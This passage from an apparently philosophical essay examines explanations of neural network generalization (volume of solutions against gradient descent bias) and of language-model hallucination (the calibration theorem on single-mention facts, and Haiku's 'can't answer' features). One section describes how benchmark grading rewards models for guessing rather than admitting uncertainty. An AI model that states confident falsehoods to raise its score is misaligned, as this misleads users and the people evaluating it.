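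This theorem explains why a random solution generalizes, and its form fits Lange's account because the question already assumes that every solution is equally likely to be chosen. But random search would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses to find a solution with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so no real network gets its weights this way.

### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training resembles a random choice, using a simplified version of MNIST. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images from different random starts, stopping each run once the network had fitted every image. They then recorded its answers to 100 new images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers.

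The comparison sample was a million sets of answers drawn from an estimate of what random weights would give if they fitted the same 10,000 images. Only 913 sets of answers appeared in both samples, but these accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average error was slightly higher after training with gradient descent (1.88%) than for the random draws (1.61%).

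The agreement is impressive because very few of the possible sets of answers are accurate. Over half of them get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main preference for good solutions is present in the network before training.

However, they used a Gaussian process instead of sampling real networks, and it matches random networks exactly only at infinite width. The same study also used the neural tangent kernel, another infinite-width theory, which describes lazy training. The sets of answers it reproduced accounted for only 65.8% of the actual training runs.

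### Guessing weights until they fit

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis, sampled real networks by redrawing every weight at random until the network fitted all its training examples. They reported that these networks generalized about as well as trained ones with a similar loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. With each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that had all fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

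| Method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Random search | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' study | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. The gradient is then tiny, and training nearly stops while some examples are still close to the boundary between the classes. Random search does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change a ReLU network's classifications. The change in starting weights therefore improved gradient descent without affecting random search.

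Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better on new images after gradient descent, but random search got about the same accuracy at every width. Width also did not change its chance of finding a network that fitted the examples. So the benefit of width came from gradient descent, not from the volume of solutions. Extra layers made random search worse and never helped gradient descent, which suggests the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

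The study used only two classes and at most 32 training images, because the computation required for random search grows too quickly. A program that guesses labels at random would fit 32 images about once in 4 billion tries.

A theoretical study supports the same conclusion about width but not about depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the task of reconstructing a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a few measurements. They proved that random search gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the measurements. In a very wide network, the entries of the table behave almost like independent random numbers, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Gradient descent still generalizes well in these wide networks.

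Alexander and colleagues also proved that random search in linear networks improves with depth until it is perfect. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant pattern, which suits a table with a simple structure. Their result about width is consistent with Madhow and Wang's theorem, whose guarantee also weakens as W grows and becomes useless if the number of examples stays the same.

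### More training data

Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images, while Peleg and Hein used at most 32. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues (2026), using large training sets and a method from molecular physics, had also found that typical solutions often generalized at least as well as carefully trained ones.

Pakman and colleagues studied networks of intermediate size whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They estimated how many of these settings have each combination of training and test accuracy with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists invented to count the states of a material at each energy level. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and tends to accept flips that lead to combinations it currently estimates to be rare. Each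 time it visits a combination, it raises its estimate of how common that combination is. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

The table below shows the basic network's results on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The last column compares the methods' error rates on new images.

| Data | Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points | Errors of random solution ÷ errors of gradient descent |
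|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The results for clothes support this well. The results for digits are less clear, because the gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage on digits grew with more data when measured by the ratio of errors. In a deeper network, the gap on digits widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points as the training set grew from 300 to 600 images. These networks have binary weights,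 so ordinary networks might behave differently.

Even if the pattern holds, Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is the basic explanation. They call that explanation "either tautological or ill-defined" because whether a setting of the weights generalizes depends on both the training set and the new data. In their view, random weights tend to produce simple functions, and good solutions occupy a large volume only when the task is simple in the same way. Madhow and Wang's argument has the same structure, since it starts by assuming that a small network can do the task.

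### Whether training is an even throw

Some versions of gradient descent come close to sampling solutions in proportion to volume and fit. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how training on random batches with a constant step size can approximate Bayesian learning, given suitable settings. The batches make each step slightly random, which keeps the weights moving. But according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would be exact only if this noise were the same throughout weight space and equally strong in all directions.

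Ordinary training does not meet these conditions. For example, if a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient is zero for every batch, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving. Engineers also usually shrink the step size over time and stop training when the weights have covered only a tiny part of the space. A large volume of solutions makes no difference if training never gets near it, and training may easily reach a solution that occupies almost no volume if the gradient leads there.

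The most direct evidence comes from Peleg and Hein, who used random search to find networks that classified every training image correctly, then trained them further with gradient descent. Accuracy on new images rose in almost every case. If gradient descent were equally likely to reach any solution, the further training would not tend to improve a typical one. At least with few training examples, gradient descent moves networks from typical solutions to unusually good ones.

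Volume can still be part of the explanation. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, the most accurate set of answers they had found became more likely, both in their estimate for random weights and after training. This is the kind of dependence Saatsi asks for, because changing the architecture changed both the volume of a good solution and how often training reached it. It does not show that the larger volume caused the better results, since max-pooling may also have changed the path gradient descent took.

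Geometry is enough to explain the sticks only if the person asking already assumes that the throw favors no direction. Someone asking why trained networks generalize does not assume that training picks evenly among the solutions, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it did not. Geometry can explain why most solutions of a certain kind are good, but explaining why a trained network is good also requires a causal account of how gradient descent reached its solution.

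## Two explanations of why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A theorem explains why language models that imitate text make such errors at a certain rate, whatever goes on inside them. A study of one model's internal features explains why that model made up an answer about one person and declined to answer about another.

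### Facts that appear only once

The theorem goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model that has learned the rules for comparing numbers can get it right without having seen it. The theorem also concerns base models, which have only gone through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Later stages, called post-training, turn a base model into an assistant.

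The argument has three steps:

1. Facts that appear once show how much is missing. Suppose the training text is a random sample of n statements from a larger source, and one fact makes up a share q of that source. The chance that the sample misses it is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance that it appears exactly once is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over all facts gives

expected share of the source that the sample misses = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ
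expected share of the sample that appears only once = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

These differ by at most 1/n, so researchers can estimate the first by counting the second. The method comes from Alan Turing.

2. A calibrated model produces unseen statements about as often as the source does. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have that probability in the source, on average. For example, if it gives each of a million statements a one-in-a-billion chance, together they should make up 0.1% of the source.

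3. Almost all unseen statements are false. Everyone has one birthday and 364 wrong ones, and if the text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing in it helps to tell them apart.

A calibrated base model must therefore state falsehoods about as often as facts appear only once in its training text.

### Twenty million people with one mention

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements about birthdays. It mentions the birthdays of 20 million people once each and those of 16 million people five times each. Single mentions make up 20% of the statements, which is the share the theorem uses, although 56% of the people are mentioned only once.

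The next statement from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being about someone new. For new people, the model can do no better than guess a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. If it has memorized every birthday it has seen, its overall error rate is 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%.

No other method can do much better and stay calibrated. With N statements, of which a share s are single mentions, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

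error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For a calibrated model, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18% in the example. With a million statements instead of 100 million, it guarantees only 8%, and with 10,000 it guarantees nothing. The 2023 version of the theorem would guarantee nothing in any of these cases, because in place of 2/364 it subtracts 300/364, or 0.82.

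### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues obtain this bound from a more general one, which connects generating statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are true statements from the source and half are random false ones. The model takes the quiz by accepting a date if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, and rejecting it otherwise. They prove that

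error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − (true answers / false answers) − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the quiz. If the model accepts a false date for someone, it has more than a 1-in-364 chance of generating that date. The same date has only a 1-in-728 chance of appearing in the quiz, because false dates make up half of the quiz items.

The other way to fail is to reject true dates. In the birthday example, the model gives every date for a new person a chance of 1 in 365, so it rejects them all. True statements about new people make up 20% of the true half of the quiz, so the model's error rate on the quiz is 10%. A calibrated model has to generate such low-probability answers 20% of the time, and hardly any of them are true, so its error rate in generating is again about twice that on the quiz.

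The general bound also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from the two words before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", since both end in "out of". If the two are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. The limit comes from the model's design, as it did for the two-unit network that could not separate a disc from a ring.

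Other errors come from a model's design but are not as inevitable. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, reliably gives the correct answer, 1.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that its statements are independent samples from a fixed source. Falsehoods in real text would probably make models err more, because models repeat them. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other differences from their idealized setting, such as several facts in one document, might instead make models err less.

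They also need an assumption they call regularity, which in its simplest form means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This seems reasonable for birthdays but less so for lunches, because some people eat the same thing every day and a model could learn their habits. They prove a weaker bound for when some unseen statements are more likely than others.

A different criticism concerns calibration. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that, under some of the same assumptions, a model that isn't calibrated also states falsehoods if it produces statements absent from its training text. They call the tendency to produce such statements innovation. If 5% of a model's statements give birthdays absent from its training text, about 5% of its statements are false, whether or not it is calibrated.

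Someone who shares Saatsi's view should prefer this version, because it identifies more exactly what the error rate depends on. But it also comes close to restating what it is meant to explain. If nearly all new statements are false, we would expect a model to state falsehoods about as often as it says something new. Calibration adds a reason why a base model says new things at all.

Das and Srivastava also point out that a statement counts as true in this framework only if the source could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it stated something Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement was correct.

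Kalai and colleagues trace the calibration of base models, which the theorem doesn't explain, to the pretraining loss. If a model gave its more probable answers too much or too little probability in total, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. That fits the theory, although Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind their theorem requires.

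### Why a model that abstains escapes

A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the program isn't calibrated. In the birthday example, the source gives dates for new people 20% of the time and the program never does, so δ is 20% and the guaranteed error rate falls to zero. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable for language models in general, as Kalai and colleagues stress.

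"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep stating falsehoods after post-training because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point more on average than "I don't know". Only one of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

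Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (They give it as 2, which doesn't match their formula.) If a model is 60% sure of its answer, answering earns an average of 0.6 points under ordinary grading but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the new rule, so abstaining scores better.

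The arithmetic proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary grading. Whether assistants guess for that reason is a causal question, because the answer depends on how far developers train and select models for their test scores. The honeycomb explanation likewise needed natural selection as well as geometry. The survey of ten tests supports the claim about incentives, but the best evidence for the causal claim would be an experiment that changes the grading during training and measures whether models guess less.

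### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the internal causes of such errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a copy that approximates part of the model with 30 million features, many of which respond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affect one another. They then tested the results by changing features in the original model, which is similar to activation patching.

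The model completed the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in a user's question which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could not find a record of him. The study found a group of "can't answer" features that the question-and-answer format seems to activate by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the suppressing features, and the model answers.

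| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Activate the known-name and known-answer features | It names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress the known-answer features | It sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Activate the unfamiliar-name features | It still does not refuse |
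| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Activate the known-answer features | It makes up an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress the known-name and known-answer features | It eventually refuses |

The answers to the last two questions, given without any intervention, come closest to explaining an ordinary error. The model responded that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. For Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not reliably name one of his papers.

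These interventions are good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers, since activating them produced invented answers and suppressing them produced refusals. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features failed to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases. The study shows that the mechanism exists in one model, but not how many of the model's errors it causes.

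### Whether error rates follow the theory

The theorem is hard to test on a real language model because nobody knows the true distribution of facts in its source, and calibration over whole statements is hard to measure. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns therefore used artificial facts and very simple models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that their results supported an empirical version of the bound. When they deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving some training examples extra weight, hallucinations fell by up to 40%. The theorem allows this because a larger δ lowers the minimum error rate it guarantees.

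In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data of real language models from two families. They then asked the models for chemical formulas with certain properties or for changes to DNA sequences. Raising the share of single-mention facts led to more discoveries, meaning correct answers that the models could not have seen. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

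This supports the idea that single mentions affect how readily a model says something new, but the researchers measured discoveries, not falsehoods. Their results also count against regularity in scientific subjects, because if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true and nearly all were false, a model could hardly ever make a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that training data makes some unseen statements more plausible than the rest. If each of these has a one-in-four chance of being true, a model that proposes them makes, on average, three false statements for every discovery. So the share of single mentions may predict how often a model goes beyond its training data, while the subject determines how often its new statements are false.

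### What each explanation predicts and lets developers change

| | Single mentions | Known-name features |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | Why calibrated base models err at a certain rate | Why Haiku answered about Karpathy and declined about Batson |
| Predicts | More errors about types of facts that often appear only once | Errors when a name is familiar but the answer is not |
| Does not predict | Which answers will be wrong | How often the model will be wrong |
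| Lets developers change | How often facts recur in training, and whether the model may abstain | How easily a familiar name suppresses a refusal |

The theorem predicts few errors about Einstein's birthday and many about people whose birthdays appear only in an obituary. It applies to every architecture, so replacing the transformer would not remove these errors if the new model were still calibrated and learned from the same text. Developers would have to add information or give up some calibration, for example by letting the model abstain.

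The circuit study suggests a more precise change, but suppressing the known-answer features everywhere would be too crude. Haiku might stop making up papers by Karpathy, but it might also fail to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. It might be better to train the model on questions that combine a familiar name with a detail it hasn't learned.

Researchers could also use the two explanations together. If developers changed the grading as Kalai and colleagues propose, researchers could check whether the "can't answer" features stay active for the question about Karpathy. That would help show whether the new grading had changed this mechanism or only taught the model to hedge more often.

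### Whether the two explanations compete

Andersen (2015), in *Complements, not competitors*, argues that describing more precisely what is to be explained can reveal several closely related explanations, some causal and some not, that complement one another. She illustrates this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall, and extends Lange's account to cover explanations of this type.

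The question of why language models state falsehoods divides easily in this way:

1. Why do calibrated base models err about as often as facts appear only once? The explanation is the theorem.
2. Why are base models calibrated? The explanation is how pretraining changes the weights.
3. Why do assistants still guess? Part of the explanation may be how people grade them.
4. Why did Haiku make up an answer about Karpathy? The explanation is the activity of certain features.

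Only the first explanation is a good candidate for a distinctively mathematical one, and even there the theorem shows that the errors are overwhelmingly likely, not that they are necessary. The first question assumes calibration, and Jha and colleagues could object that this hides a causal fact. But the second question is about that fact and has a causal answer, so the two explanations together do not leave it out.

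Neither the theorem nor the circuit can replace the other. A complete diagram of Haiku's features would not show that a different base model must make errors about birthdays, and the theorem cannot show why Haiku declined to answer about Batson. If a base model never made mistakes about birthdays missing from its training text, we could infer from the theorem that it wasn't calibrated, but not what made it abstain.

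Andersen's argument therefore works well for these four questions, but the explanations can still compete over a particular error. The false claim about Karpathy is probably not an example of the theorem, because the theorem applies to base models and Haiku had gone through post-training. Kalai and Vempala also say that there is no statistical reason for models to make up references, because most publications appear in training text more than once. To find out which explanation accounts for more of an assistant's errors, researchers could check how often the correct answers appear in its training text and whether its known-name features were active when it answered incorrectly.
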